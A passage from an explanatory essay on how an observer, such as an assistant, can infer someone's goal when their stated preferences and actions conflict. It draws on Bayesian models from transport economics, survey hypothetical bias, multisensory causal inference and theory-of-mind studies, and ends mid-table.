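| 20% chance that her words are uninformative | 0.07 |
| 20% chance that all three lunches are uninformative | 0.39 |

In the last row, the uninformative lunches are coin tosses. The two mixtures use the same evidence and the same amount of doubt, and differ only in which source the designer chose to doubt.

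### Which source is at fault

The conflict itself can't settle that choice. Suppose an observer watches Alice make hundreds of different decisions and hears her state a preference before each one. Her words match her goal with probability p, her actions match it with probability q, the errors are independent, and each decision has two equally likely goals. Her words and actions then agree with probability

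pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Suppose a speaker's words and actions each point to one of two answers, and their errors are independent. If her words are right 90% of the time and her actions 80%, they agree 74% of the time. Swapping the two figures gives the same result. More data of this kind would give an observer a more precise estimate of how often her words and actions conflict, but no information about which is more reliable.

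A third source of evidence can help show whether a speaker's words or actions are more reliable. Suppose a friend who knows Alice well guesses her goal each time, and the guesses agree with her words in 82% of cases and with her actions in 74%. If the friend's errors are independent of the errors in Alice's words and actions, her words are the more reliable source. But a friend who learned about her tastes by listening to her would agree with her words even when they were false.

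Later outcomes can serve the same purpose. An assistant that orders toast can find out whether Alice eats it, sends it back or asks for it again. These outcomes are informative only to the extent that they don't repeat the original error. Alice might send the toast back in another moment of weakness, for example.

A system that deals with the same person repeatedly can learn from many outcomes, provided it finds out who was right each time. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested whether language models can use such outcomes. A model followed two speakers' instructions for building structures from coloured blocks, and saw the intended structure after each attempt. Both speakers sometimes left out a colour or a number. The model could always fill in the missing detail correctly by copying it from the previous structure with one speaker, but in only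 4 of 12 cases with the other.

A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. If the answer always led to a correct structure, asking earned a net 5 points. Guessing earned 10 with the reliable speaker and lost 3.3 on average with the unreliable one. A model should therefore ask whenever it estimates that its guess has less than a 75% chance of being right.

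The three models, all released in 2025, reported less confidence in their guesses with the unreliable speaker, but Bila and colleagues found that they didn't use that confidence well when deciding whether to ask. Some asked too often regardless of who was speaking, and others guessed when they should have asked. Learning a reliability weight is therefore not enough, because a system may detect that a speaker is unreliable and still fail to act on it.

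### Pooling survey answers with real choices

Transport economists have worked on a version of this problem since at least Ben-Akiva and Morikawa's *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990). Planners want to know who would use a train service that doesn't exist yet. They can't learn this from past journeys, and survey answers may be unreliable, so Ben-Akiva and Morikawa estimate a single model from both.

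Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, applied it to a Japanese rail operator that was planning to replace ordinary carriages with better ones. The model assumes that travellers make the same trade-offs between attributes such as time and cost in a survey as on a real journey, though perhaps with a different amount of noise:

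real journeys: P(option) ∝ exp(value)

survey answers: P(option) ∝ exp(μ × value)

The scale factor μ is the β for survey answers divided by the β for real choices, so it is below 1 if the answers are noisier. Estimating it requires data on real choices as well as survey answers, because in survey answers alone, weak preferences stated carefully look the same as strong preferences stated carelessly. If time and cost both matter three-quarters as much in the survey answers as in the real choices, μ is 0.75. If time matters half as much in the answers and cost matters twice as much, no single μ will fit, and the assumption that the answers and choices reflect the same trade-offs is probably wrong.

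In the rail study, μ was estimated at 1.33, which was not significantly different from 1, so the survey answers seemed about as consistent as the real choices. But the two sources gave different estimates of what business travellers would pay to save an hour on the main part of the journey: about 1,500 yen from real journeys and 400 from the survey, with 560 from the pooled model.

Those estimates were imprecise, so the gap might be chance. But the log-likelihoods that Morikawa and colleagues report allow a standard test of whether the trade-offs were the same. If they were, the pooled model would fit this much worse than separate models only about one time in 400. The test is rough, since some travellers answered several survey questions, but it suggests that the estimate of μ depends on a doubtful assumption here. Hensher, Rose and Greene (2007), in *Combining RP and SP data*, argue that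 a popular shortcut for estimating μ is biased, and compare it with a model that accounts for one person giving several answers.

Morikawa and colleagues handled disagreement differently, by letting each source have its own baseline liking for rail and bus but predicting with only the baselines from real journeys. Their model predicted that running more of the better trains would raise rail's share of trips from 73.5% to 77.4%. Using the real baselines makes sense because the operator wanted to know what travellers would do. An assistant meant to work out what Alice would endorse on reflection has no comparable reason to treat what she actually eats for lunch as the standard.

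### How much people overstate in surveys

Hypothetical bias is economists' term for the gap between what people say in a survey they would do and what they do when the choice is real. Economists usually test for it by asking people what they would pay for something and comparing the answers with what people actually pay.

*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, by Murphy, Allen and colleagues, collected 83 comparisons of stated and actual payments from 28 studies. The median ratio of stated to actual payment was 1.35, but a few extreme cases, including one above 25, raised the mean to 2.60. Overstatement grew with the amount, and their model predicted almost none for a stated value of $10 and a factor of two for $32.50. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 462 observations from 87 studies, also finds overstatement by a factor of two.

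Survey answers can also be noisier than real choices without being too high, which Stefani, Scarpa and Lombardi (2014) examined in an addendum to the analysis by Murphy and colleagues. On average, the spread of real payments was about two-thirds of the spread of stated ones. But if everyone doubled the sum they named, the spread would double too, without anyone becoming less consistent. In the sixteen observations that isolate random error, the average ratio of real to stated was 0.90. The sample is small and the ratios vary widely, but this suggests that survey answers are only slightly noisier than real choices. A reliability weight can correct for that noise but not for overstatement, which is the larger problem in these data.

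The direction and size of the bias also depend on the question. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, reviewed 57 studies in which people chose between described options. Seven of the ten health studies found little or no bias, while nearly all the transport studies found a significant one. Several transport studies found that people understate what they would pay to save time. Many studies found that people exaggerate how likely they are to buy or donate at all, but are fairly accurate about how they would trade one feature against another. In one experiment, people overstated their contributions to a wildlife campaign but not their spending on a morally neutral voucher, perhaps because people like to think of themselves as generous.

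One of the food studies described by Haghani and colleagues resembles Alice's case. Information about health risks had more influence on hypothetical choices, while information about taste had more influence when people had to buy and eat the food. If Alice is like them, her statements will favour toast more than her choices do.

An observer can build a speaker's bias towards certain answers directly into the likelihood. Suppose people who want toast say "toast" 95% of the time, and people who want cake say "toast" 40% of the time because it sounds better. Hearing "toast" then favours toast by only 2.4 to 1, but hearing "cake" favours cake by 12 to 1. A single reliability weight for everything Alice says would discount her admission that she wants cake as heavily as her claim that she wants toast.

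## Inferring whether the words and the actions come from the same goal

Weighting words and actions by their reliability assumes that both are about the same goal. When Alice asks for toast but eats cake, that assumption is in doubt. Perception researchers have studied a simpler version of this problem. What people see, hear and feel can also conflict, and combining these signals only makes sense if they come from the same object.

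### Averaging two estimates

Suppose someone looks at a block while holding it between finger and thumb. Sight gives one estimate of its width and touch gives another, and each estimate varies a little from one attempt to the next. The variance, σ², measures this scatter. If the errors are independent, follow a bell curve and average out to zero, the most precise way to combine the estimates is:

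combined estimate = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Each estimate, or cue, gets a weight proportional to the inverse of its variance. If touch has four times the variance of sight, sight gets a weight of 0.8 and touch a weight of 0.2. If a block looks 60 mm wide and feels 50 mm wide, the combined estimate is 58 mm. Its variance is 0.8 times that of sight alone, so adding touch still makes the estimate more precise.

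People do something very close to this. *A Bayesian view on multimodal cue integration* (Ernst, 2006) describes an experiment in which four people judged the size of a bar they could see, feel or both. The researchers added varying amounts of noise to the picture and made the seen and felt sizes differ by up to 6 mm. Based on how precisely people judged each cue alone, the formula predicted that the weight on sight would fall from 0.78 to 0.16 as the noise increased. The sizes people perceived matched this prediction well. Their judgements were also more precise with both cues, which wouldn't have happened if they had relied on sight in some trials and touch in others.

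But suppose the block looks 60 mm wide and feels 10 mm wide. The formula gives 50 mm. Most people would conclude that they were looking at one block and holding another, but the formula can't produce that answer. Its weights depend only on the variances, so it averages the cues however far apart they are. It also gives the 50 mm estimate the same precision as if the cues had agreed perfectly. Ernst points out that fully fused cues produce the same percept whether both indicate a medium size or they differ radically and average out to a medium size. The joint model of words and actions lost information in a similar way when it rescaled its probabilities.

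### One cause or two

*Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* (Körding, Beierholm and colleagues, 2007) adds common-cause inference before the averaging. The observer first judges whether two pieces of evidence come from the same source, for example when a person sees a flash and hears a tone at the same moment.

The model allows two possibilities. With one cause (C = 1), it draws a single position, s, from a bell curve centred straight ahead. With two causes (C = 2), it draws separate positions for the flash and the tone from that same curve. In either case it then adds independent noise, which gives the position where the person sees the flash, x_V, and the position where they hear the tone, x_A. Before any evidence, the probability of one cause is p_common. Bayes' rule then gives:

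P(C = 1 | x_V, x_A) = p_common × L₁ / [p_common × L₁ + (1 − p_common) × L₂]

L₁ and L₂ are the likelihoods of the two sensed positions under one cause and under two:

L₁ = ∫ P(x_V | s) P(x_A | s) P(s) ds

L₂ = ∫ P(x_V | s_V) P(s_V) ds_V × ∫ P(x_A | s_A) P(s_A) ds_A

With bell curves throughout, these integrals have exact solutions. If σ_V, σ_A and σ_P are the standard deviations for sight, hearing and the spread of positions, then:

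L₁ ∝ exp{−[(x_V − x_A)²σ_P² + x_V²σ_A² + x_A²σ_V²] / 2D}

where D = σ_V²σ_A² + σ_V²σ_P² + σ_A²σ_P². The squared mismatch between the cues appears in the exponent, so a single cause becomes implausible quickly as they move apart.

The observer still has to say where the tone was. The model works out one estimate on the assumption of a common cause and another from hearing alone, then averages them:

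estimate for tone = P(C = 1 | x_V, x_A) × (estimate from both cues) + P(C = 2 | x_V, x_A) × (estimate from hearing alone)

The estimate from both cues is the inverse-variance average, with the expectation that things lie straight ahead acting as a third cue.

To test the model, Körding and colleagues had 19 people locate flashes and tones, each lasting 35 milliseconds, at five positions 5° apart. After each pair, participants pressed one button for the flash and another for the tone. The model has four adjustable numbers and explained 97% of the variance in the responses, while forced averaging explained 56%. The fitted prior probability of a common cause was 0.28. Sight was more precise than hearing, with a standard deviation of about 2° compared with 9°.

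With these values, if the flash seems to be straight ahead and the tone seems to come from 20° to one side, the probability of a common cause falls from 0.28 to 0.14. The common-cause model then places the tone 11° from the centre, compared with 1° under forced averaging and 13° using hearing alone. If both seem to come from straight ahead, the probability rises from 0.28 to only 0.39, because hearing is so imprecise that the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

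Forced averaging fits poorly, though, and a model that never combines the cues came much closer to the common-cause model. Its average log-likelihood was 25 units below the common-cause model's, against 311 units for forced averaging. Rohe and Noppeney (2015), in *Cortical Hierarchies Perform Bayesian Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, found the same ordering in five people. The common-cause model explained 82% of the variance, compared with 79% for never combining and 61% for forced averaging. The evidence that people don't always average is overwhelming, but the common-cause model's advantage over keeping the cues apart is smaller.

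Körding and colleagues also applied the model to an earlier experiment in which people said whether a flash and a sound had the same cause. When people reported two causes, they tended to place the sound further from the flash than it was. The model reproduces this error through a selection effect, because the trials that people judge to have two causes are mostly those in which noise has pushed the heard position away from the flash. For the same reason, a researcher who studied only cases in which someone's words and actions seemed unrelated would probably overestimate the usual gap between them.

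### Why precise cues make a mismatch more telling

The same mismatch can count for or against a common cause, depending on how precise the cues are. Suppose a flash and a tone seem to be 6° apart, 3° on either side of straight ahead, and that positions in general have a standard deviation of 10°. If errors in sight and hearing each have a standard deviation of 1°, the mismatch favours two causes by about 1,000 to 1, because cues that precise would almost never land 6° apart if they came from the same place. If both standard deviations are 5°, it favours one cause by 5 to 4, since cues from the same place would often land that far apart.

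Sun, Chen and Zeng (2026), in *Decoding self-motion*, review this effect in people's sense of their own movement, where the eyes and the balance organs of the inner ear can disagree. They add that few experiments have varied precision and mismatch independently. The effect is therefore better established as a consequence of the model than as human behavior. They also list other rules that would make one cue's influence fade as the mismatch grows, such as combining the cues only when they differ by less than a fixed amount.

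The judgement about causes may also affect what an observer learns. Liu, Huang and Zeng (2026) argue in *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* that a repeated mismatch should lead the brain to readjust its senses only if it attributes both cues to the same event. Similarly, repeated cakes give an assistant a reason to revise what it takes Alice to mean by "toast" if her lunches express the same goal as her requests, but not if something else produces the lunches.

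### A temptation that explains every cake

For Alice, temptation can play the part of the second cause. As before, toast and cake start out equally likely, her sentence favours toast by 9 to 1, and at each lunch she picks the food that fits her goal with probability 0.8. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that temptation controls her lunches, in which case she eats cake every time, whatever her goal. After three cakes, the likelihoods are:

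P(three cakes | wants toast) = 0.9 × 0.2³ + 0.1 × 1 = 0.107

P(three cakes | wants cake) = 0.9 × 0.8³ + 0.1 × 1 = 0.561

Without temptation, these would be 0.008 and 0.512, a ratio of 64 to 1 for cake. With temptation, the ratio is about 5.2 to 1. Her sentence changes the odds to 9 to 5.2 for toast, so the probability that she wants toast is 0.63, compared with 0.12 without temptation.

Nearly all of the change comes from the first likelihood. Someone who wants toast would hardly ever eat three cakes by accident, so if she does eat them, temptation is by far the best explanation, even if its prior probability is modest. A 10% chance that she chose her lunches by coin toss, as in the mixtures of the previous section, would raise the probability that she wants toast only to 0.27, because coin tosses produce three cakes just one time in eight.

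The result also depends on a single temptation covering all three lunches. If temptation had a separate 10% chance of occurring at each lunch, each cake would favour the cake goal by 2.9 to 1, three cakes would favour it by 25 to 1, and the probability of toast would be 0.26. *Causal inference shapes crossmodal postdiction in multisensory integration* similarly models perception with a single judgement about causes that covers three flashes and beeps in a row.

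As with those mixtures, Alice's words also affect how the observer interprets her lunches. After three cakes, the probability of temptation is 30% if she said nothing, 19% if she said "cake", and 66% if she said "toast".

Reliability matters here too. Suppose the sentence and each ordinary lunch favoured the matching goal by 99 to 1. One cake after the word "toast", which left the joint model at even odds, would then raise the probability of temptation from 10% to 85%, compared with only 30% for the original, less reliable sources.

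However, the result depends on how temptation works. The table gives the probability that Alice wants toast after she says "toast" and then eats only cake.

| What the observer assumes | 1 cake | 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No temptation | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.002 | Below 0.001 |
| 10% chance of a temptation that always produces cake | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 10% chance of a temptation that produces cake 80% of the time | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

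In the second row, every cake after the third makes it more likely that Alice wants toast. This odd result comes from the numbers rather than from anything about Alice. Someone who simply wants cake still picks toast at one lunch in five, so a long run of cake fits an irresistible temptation better than it fits a liking for cake.

That version also depends on Alice never choosing toast. In the first section, she chose cake nine times and toast once. That one choice of toast rules out a temptation she can never resist, so the odds return to about 7,000 to 1 for cake, even with her sentence included.

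The third row avoids both problems, because temptation there produces cake exactly as regularly as a real liking would. One toast makes almost no difference. However many cakes she eats, they can never favour the cake goal by more than 10 to 1, a limit equal to one divided by the assumed chance of temptation. The probability of toast would eventually fall to 0.08 if the chance of temptation were 1%, and would settle at 0.73 if it were 30%.

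Even a small chance of a second cause therefore changes the result in the long run. *Forced Fusion in Multisensory Heading Estimation* makes the same point about perception. An observer can still separate strongly conflicting cues if their prior for a common cause is close to 1, but not if it is exactly 1.

The chance of temptation is harder to set. Perception researchers estimate the prior for a common cause from hundreds of trials, and similar experiments still gave 0.28 in one laboratory and 0.48 in another. An observer can't learn anything about Alice from either figure. As with the mixtures, the observer also has to choose which source to doubt. If the observer assumes a 10% chance that Alice says "toast" whatever she wants, and no temptation, the probability of toast is 0.07. If the observer allows for both possibilities, it is 0.48.

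### Where goals differ from flashes and tones

Halfway between two positions there is another position, but there is nothing halfway between wanting toast and wanting cake. The observer can still average, as long as it averages probabilities instead of goals. If temptation controls the lunches, they carry no information and only her sentence counts, which gives toast a probability of 0.90. Otherwise the earlier figure of 0.12 applies. Weighting these by the probabilities of the two explanations gives:

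P(wants toast) = 0.66 × 0.90 + 0.34 × 0.12 = 0.63

An observer could instead settle on the likelier explanation and ignore the other, which would leave the probability at 0.90. Chan, Stiles and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Causal Inference Accounts for Multisensory Filling-In at the Blind Spot*, fitted both rules to 20 people who counted flashes and beeps, along with a third rule that picks an explanation at random in proportion to its probability. No rule best described most of them. For an assistant, averaging seems clearly better. Settling on temptation would ignore a one-in-three chance that Alice's lunches do reflect what she wants, and make the assistant much too sure of its answer.

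A more serious difference is that words and actions can have separate causes and both still matter. In the flash-and-tone experiments, the task determines which estimate to report. Someone who decides that the flash and the tone came from different places keeps both estimates, because the flash is still good evidence of where the flash was. Similarly, if temptation produces Alice's lunches, they are poor evidence of her goal but very good evidence of her next lunch. After she says "toast" and eats cake three times, the version with an irresistible temptation gives a 63% probability that she wants toast and a 91% probability that she will eat cake tomorrow. These figures are consistent because she can want toast and still eat cake.

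Actions can also have several causes at once. Sun and colleagues point out that the movement a person sees may come from their own motion, from objects moving around them, or from a mixture, so a model with only "common" and "separate" causes is a simplification. Likewise, Alice's lunch may result partly from her considered goal, partly from temptation and partly from what the canteen had left.

In other cases, words and actions supply different parts of the same goal. Ernst distinguishes redundant cues, such as the seen and felt size of an object, from complementary ones, such as its colour and weight, and notes that the two kinds must be combined by different rules. The traveller who asked for a cheap flight without mentioning a dislike of long layovers gave complementary information, so it would be wrong to average the traveller's words and actions or to conclude that they are unrelated.

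It may be more realistic to assume that the goal a person states and the goal they act on are different but usually close. Körding and colleagues tested an earlier model of this kind, in which the flash and the tone always have separate positions that tend to be near each other. It fitted their data less well than the common-cause model. This favors the common-cause model for flashes and tones, which often do come from one place, but it is weak evidence about goals.

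### The missing study of speech and action

No published study appears to have fitted a common-cause model to people's words and actions to infer their goals. The temptation calculation is therefore an extension by analogy, and its 10% figure is only an example.

The closest study tested how people judge a speaker's location rather than her goals. *Prior expectations guide multisensory integration during face-to-face communication* (Mazzi, Ferrari and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 34 people each. Participants watched videos of a speaker whose voice and image could be up to 18° apart, and reported the position of one or the other. In half of the trials, the speaker looked up at the participant and said a word. In the other half, she kept her head down and made a meaningless vowel sound.

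The fitted prior for a common cause was higher when the speaker addressed the participant, by 0.08 in the first experiment and 0.11 in the second. People seem to expect more strongly that a voice and a body belong together when both are directed at them. But one condition used a moving picture and a real word, while the other used a still picture and a bare vowel, so the speaker's apparent intention to communicate may not fully explain the difference.

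When Mazzi and colleagues compared more models, the best fit was a simpler rule that combines voice and image whenever they are within a fixed distance of each other. Its predictions were very similar to those of the common-cause model. The difference would matter when inferring goals, because the simpler rule doesn't depend on how precise the cues are. Someone who judged Alice by it would consider how far her lunches were from her words, but not how reliable either had been. A designer doesn't have to copy people here, because the argument for considering reliability holds whether or not people do so.

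Even for flashes and tones, the usual form of the model needs correcting. *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference* (Liu, Holland and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,000 trials from each of 15 people. Participants' errors grew towards the edges of the scene, although most models assume constant noise, and their expectations about position didn't follow a simple bell curve. The researchers could detect this because they knew where every flash and tone had been.

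A similar study of goals would need speakers whose real goals the researchers knew. It would vary how reliable the speakers' words and actions were and how strongly the two conflicted, then ask observers what each speaker wanted and whether the words and actions served the same goal. Sun and colleagues report that asking both kinds of question about the same stimuli narrows down the possible models more than asking either alone. The researchers could easily know the goals by assigning them, but that would remove the temptation, as in the calibration test where Alice only pretends to want toast.

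## False beliefs, changed goals and slips in honest speakers

Assigning someone a goal in an experiment removes temptation but doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes. A player told to fetch a red gem can still look in the wrong box or waste a key. Researchers have therefore been able to test how observers interpret honest people's mistakes.

Suppose Ben tells his housemate that he would like tea, then opens the coffee tin. He is being honest and isn't giving in to a craving. Tea and coffee start out equally likely, his sentence favours tea by 9 to 1, and he opens the tin that suits his goal 19 times in 20. Opening the coffee tin therefore favours coffee by 19 to 1, and the probability that he wants tea is 0.32.

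That number is a compromise between his words and his action, and it gives his housemate no idea why the two conflict. She can look for a reason by adding hidden causes to the model:

P(words, actions | goal) = sum over causes of P(cause) × P(words | goal, cause) × P(actions | goal, cause)

For each possible cause, she asks how Ben would speak and act if that cause were the real one, and weights the answer by how likely the cause was beforehand. His words are the better guide under some causes and his action is under others, and the causes lead to different predictions about what he will do next.

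### A false belief that misdirects the action

Ben may want tea but open the coffee tin because he believes someone swapped the contents. Suppose there is a 10% chance that he believes this. He then opens the coffee tin with probability 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14 if he wants tea, and 0.86 if he wants coffee. Opening the tin now favours coffee by only about 6 to 1, and the probability that he wants tea rises to 0.59. If this explanation is right, his words show what he wants and his action shows where he thinks it is, so he will look inside, close the tin and try the other one.

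Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, tested whether people infer beliefs and desires together in this way. Sixteen people watched animations of a student looking for lunch on a campus with parking spots for two of three possible food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican). In one animation, the student can see the Korean truck from his office but walks past it and around a building. There he sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that he most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find that truck behind the building, although his final choice alone would suggest that he likes Korean food best.

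The model reaches the same conclusion by multiplying four terms:

P(beliefs, desires, view, situation | actions) ∝ P(actions | new beliefs, desires) × P(new beliefs | view, old beliefs) × P(view | situation) × P(old beliefs, desires, situation)

The student updates his beliefs based on what he can see, then chooses his actions by the β rule. Each step carries a small penalty, so walking past a truck is evidence that he hoped for something better.

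Across 73 scenarios, the model's predictions correlated with the average human rating at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A version that assumed the student always knew where the trucks were couldn't predict the belief ratings (−0.02) and did worse on desires (0.72). Ignoring what someone believes therefore makes inferences about what they want less accurate. The belief result is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, because a simple formula based on the direction of movement predicted those ratings almost as well (0.77). Baker and colleagues also left out five scenarios in which the student's movements didn't fit the assumption of a rational agent, so the results only cover behaviour that some belief and desire could explain.

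In another experiment, participants knew which food carts the student preferred and had to work out from his route where the carts were. The model predicted their answers well (0.91). Similarly, if Ben's housemate is sure that he wants tea, his opening the coffee tin is some evidence that the tea is in there and that she is the one with the false belief.

### What a statement about belief adds

It would help if someone said what Ben believed. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that evaluates statements about people's beliefs. The statements, such as "The player believes that box 3 is empty," describe a player in a puzzle who is looking for keys hidden in boxes.

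A language model first translates the sentence into a formula about the probability that the player assigns to something. "Believes" means a probability of at least 0.75, "must" at least 0.95 and "might" at least 0.20. The rest of the system infers which goals and beliefs would make the player's moves sensible. It then adds up the probability of all the belief states in which the formula is true, and adjusts the result as if the sentence had started with an even chance of being true.

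In one puzzle, the player first walks away from box 3, which makes it more plausible that they believe the box is empty. They then find box 2 empty and head back towards box 3, which makes this less plausible. It also becomes less plausible that they *initially* believed box 3 was empty, but the drop is smaller because they may have changed their mind after looking in box 2.

Ying and colleagues had one group of people write sentences about the player's beliefs and nearly 200 others rate a selection of them. The model's scores correlated with the average ratings at 0.76. When the researchers made the model assume the player already knew where the keys were, the correlation fell to 0.10. They chose the probability thresholds to fit these same ratings, which somewhat favors the full model, but they report that the full model still beat the simplified versions when they deliberately gave it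 bad settings.

All these sentences came from onlookers, and the player never spoke. The model can be used to check whether "Ben thinks the tea is in the coffee tin" fits Ben's actions. Interpreting Ben's own remark, "The tea must be in here", would also require modelling how likely he is to say something given what he believes. With that addition, a remark about where things are could resolve a conflict between his words and actions that repeating "I want tea" would not.

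### A false belief that corrupts the request

A false belief can also affect what Ben says. Suppose he wants coffee but thinks it has run out, so he asks for tea. Then he picks up the coffee tin, notices that it is heavy, opens it, and makes coffee. His action is the better guide to what he wants, and his request shows only what he would have settled for. He would probably have asked for coffee at the start if his housemate had told him she had bought more.

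In the model, if there is a 10% chance that he thinks the coffee is finished, he says "tea" with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 when he wants coffee, up from 0.10. His sentence then favours tea by 5 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, and after he opens the tin the probability that he wants tea is 0.21. This possible false belief lowers the probability of tea, whereas a 10% chance of a false belief about what is in the tins raised it. An observer therefore needs to know what he may be misinformed about before treating that possibility as a reason to trust either his words or his actions.

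Requests can also name the wrong object. If Ben asks for "the red tin" because he thinks it holds coffee, but the coffee is now in the blue one, a helpful housemate passes him the blue tin. Southgate, Chevallier and Csibra, in *Seventeen-month-olds appeal to false beliefs to interpret others' referential communication*, reported that infants interpret mistaken speakers this way. But FORRT's record of the study, in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat it, by Wenzel and colleagues in 2020, which failed. Only the adults in that attempt showed any sign of taking the speaker's false belief into account. Adults can evidently make the correction, but it may not come as early or as easily as the original study suggested.

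### A change of goal after speaking

Ben may have wanted tea when he spoke and then changed his mind. To allow for this, the observer adds a probability, h, that his goal switches at each step. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, give the exact rule for two alternatives. In terms of odds, the observer first adjusts the old odds for a possible switch:

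adjusted odds = [(1 − h) × old odds + h] / [h × old odds + (1 − h)]

The observer then multiplies the resulting odds by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence. With h = 0.1, Ben's sentence gives odds of 9 to 1 for tea, which shrink to about 4.6 to 1 by the time he reaches for a tin. When he opens the coffee tin, the probability that he now wants tea falls to 0.19.

The probability that Ben wanted tea when he asked for it is 0.59, the same as with the false belief about the tins. The two match because both causes give a 10% chance that someone who sincerely asked for tea goes to the coffee tin. If Ben is wrong about the tins, he still wants tea, but if he has changed his mind, his request was sincere and is now out of date.

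Later evidence counts for more because the goal has had less time to change since. If nothing else happened, the probability of tea after Ben's sentence would fall from 0.90 to 0.63 after five steps and 0.54 after ten. However much old evidence there is, the adjusted odds can never exceed (1 − h)/h, which is 9 to 1 when h = 0.1. Even if Ben had asked for tea twenty times, a single look in the coffee tin would bring the probability of tea down to 0.32 or less. There is no limit when the goal is fixed (h = 0), and old evidence has no effect when h = 0.5.

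People seem to adjust how often they expect a source to change. In one experiment by Glaze and colleagues, participants judged which of two triangles was producing a series of stars on a screen. The source switched between the triangles at a rate that varied between blocks of trials. For 43 of 48 people, a model in which they adjusted their assumed switching rate between blocks fitted better than one in which they didn't. The rates people seemed to assume tracked the true ones, though imperfectly.

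The 2009 maze study by Baker and colleagues applied the idea to goals. When people judged a figure's goal while the figure was moving, their ratings correlated at 0.97 with a model that allowed the goal to switch and at 0.82 with a model that kept one fixed goal. The gap was much wider when other people judged the figure's earlier goal after seeing its path, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.57.

A cruder rule based only on the figure's latest move did nearly as well as the switching model, at 0.96 and 0.91, but it failed in a few revealing cases. If the figure had gone around a wall instead of through a gap towards goal B, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even though the latest moves fitted both goals equally well. One clear step towards B then changed their minds, which suggests that people remember old evidence but readily give it up.

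### When one speaker contradicts themselves

The same reasoning applies when a speaker contradicts their own earlier statement, except that their belief has changed rather than their goal. Mascaro and Kovács (2026), in *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction*, hid a toy in one of two boxes and had adults point out its location to 40 infants aged 15 months. In one trial, one adult pointed to one box and said "It's here!", then pointed to the other and said "Oh! It's here!" In another trial, a different adult pointed to the second box.

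When one adult pointed to both boxes, 27 of the 40 infants first searched the second box, more than chance would explain (p = 0.04). When two adults disagreed, 16 did, which is compatible with guessing. A general preference for the latest information can't explain the difference, because it would have favoured the second box in both trials. The infants apparently took one person's second message as replacing the first, but had no reason to prefer either of two equally reliable people. The effect is modest, with 18 infants changing their choice between trials in the predicted direction and seven in the opposite direction.

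Mascaro and Kovács offer several explanations, which their results don't distinguish between. Infants may assume that speakers don't assert contradictions, that people say what they believe and have consistent beliefs, or that people who communicate don't work against their own aims.

They also studied how nine-month-olds interpret actions. One gloved hand collected blocks until another grabbed its wrist and stopped it from reaching the last one. A screen then rose to show that both hands belonged to one person. Infants looked at this for 14.6 seconds on average, compared with 9.7 seconds when there had been no last block to reach for, which suggests that they had expected two people. The difference appeared only among infants who saw the last-block version first. The result still resembles common-cause inference, because conflicting actions made a single source less plausible. Neither experiment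 set a person's words against their actions, so they don't show how infants would interpret Ben.

### Errors in planning and execution

Ben may know where the tea is, still want it, and simply make a mistake. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, modelled mistakes at three levels:

- **Actions.** At each step there is a small chance that the person does something other than what they planned. Ben reaches for the tea and picks up the tin next to it. He will probably put it back at once.
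- **Plans.** The person thinks only a few steps ahead, acts on that partial plan and then plans again. Ben opens the coffee tin to get the measuring spoon, without thinking that the tea comes in bags. He may go on for several steps before he turns back.
- **Goals.** The person temporarily pursues something similar to what they intended. Ben starts making coffee out of habit, and could get as far as pouring it.

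Ben's words are the better guide in all three cases. The last one looks like a change of mind until the end, when Ben would drink the coffee happily if he had changed his mind but be annoyed if he had been absent-minded. The model doesn't cover speech, but people also make slips of the tongue. If Ben said "tea" when he meant "coffee", his action is the better guide, and he will carry on making coffee.

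Alanqary and colleagues tested the model in two experiments. In the first, 18 people watched a figure collect keys to reach one of three gems. In one animation, the figure used its only key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem and got stuck at the second. People recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, and the model made the same inference. Under the ordinary β rule, probability shifted towards the yellow gem because that was the only one the figure could still reach.

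In the second experiment, 27 people watched a figure stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it spelled "paer", people guessed "pear". The β rule favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". An observer who judges goals only by what a person is now closest to achieving will misread someone whose mistake has brought them closer to a different goal.

The full model's predictions correlated with human judgements at 0.87 for the gems and 0.86 for the blocks, better overall than the β rule or any version of the model with one kind of mistake removed. The β rule did slightly better when the only mistakes were a few false steps on the way to a gem, and it also did well on planning mistakes in the block task that took one or two moves to undo. An observer may therefore need only random noise to explain an error as brief as picking up the wrong tin.

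The researchers also asked people about the last two animations they had seen. People noticed 81% of mistakes in the gem task and 70% in the block task, but correctly identified mistaken actions only 20% of the time. Evidently they could work out what the figure wanted even when they couldn't say what had gone wrong. Similarly, Ben's housemate may be right to keep making tea even if she misjudges why he opened the coffee tin.

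### What the next action reveals

The table compares the causes numerically. Every row keeps the original 1 in 20 chance of opening the wrong tin by accident, and each of the last three rows adds one more cause with a prior probability of 10%.

| What the observer allows for | He wanted tea when he spoke | He wants tea now | What he does next if this cause is at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a slip of the hand | 0.32 | 0.32 | Puts the tin back and takes the tea |
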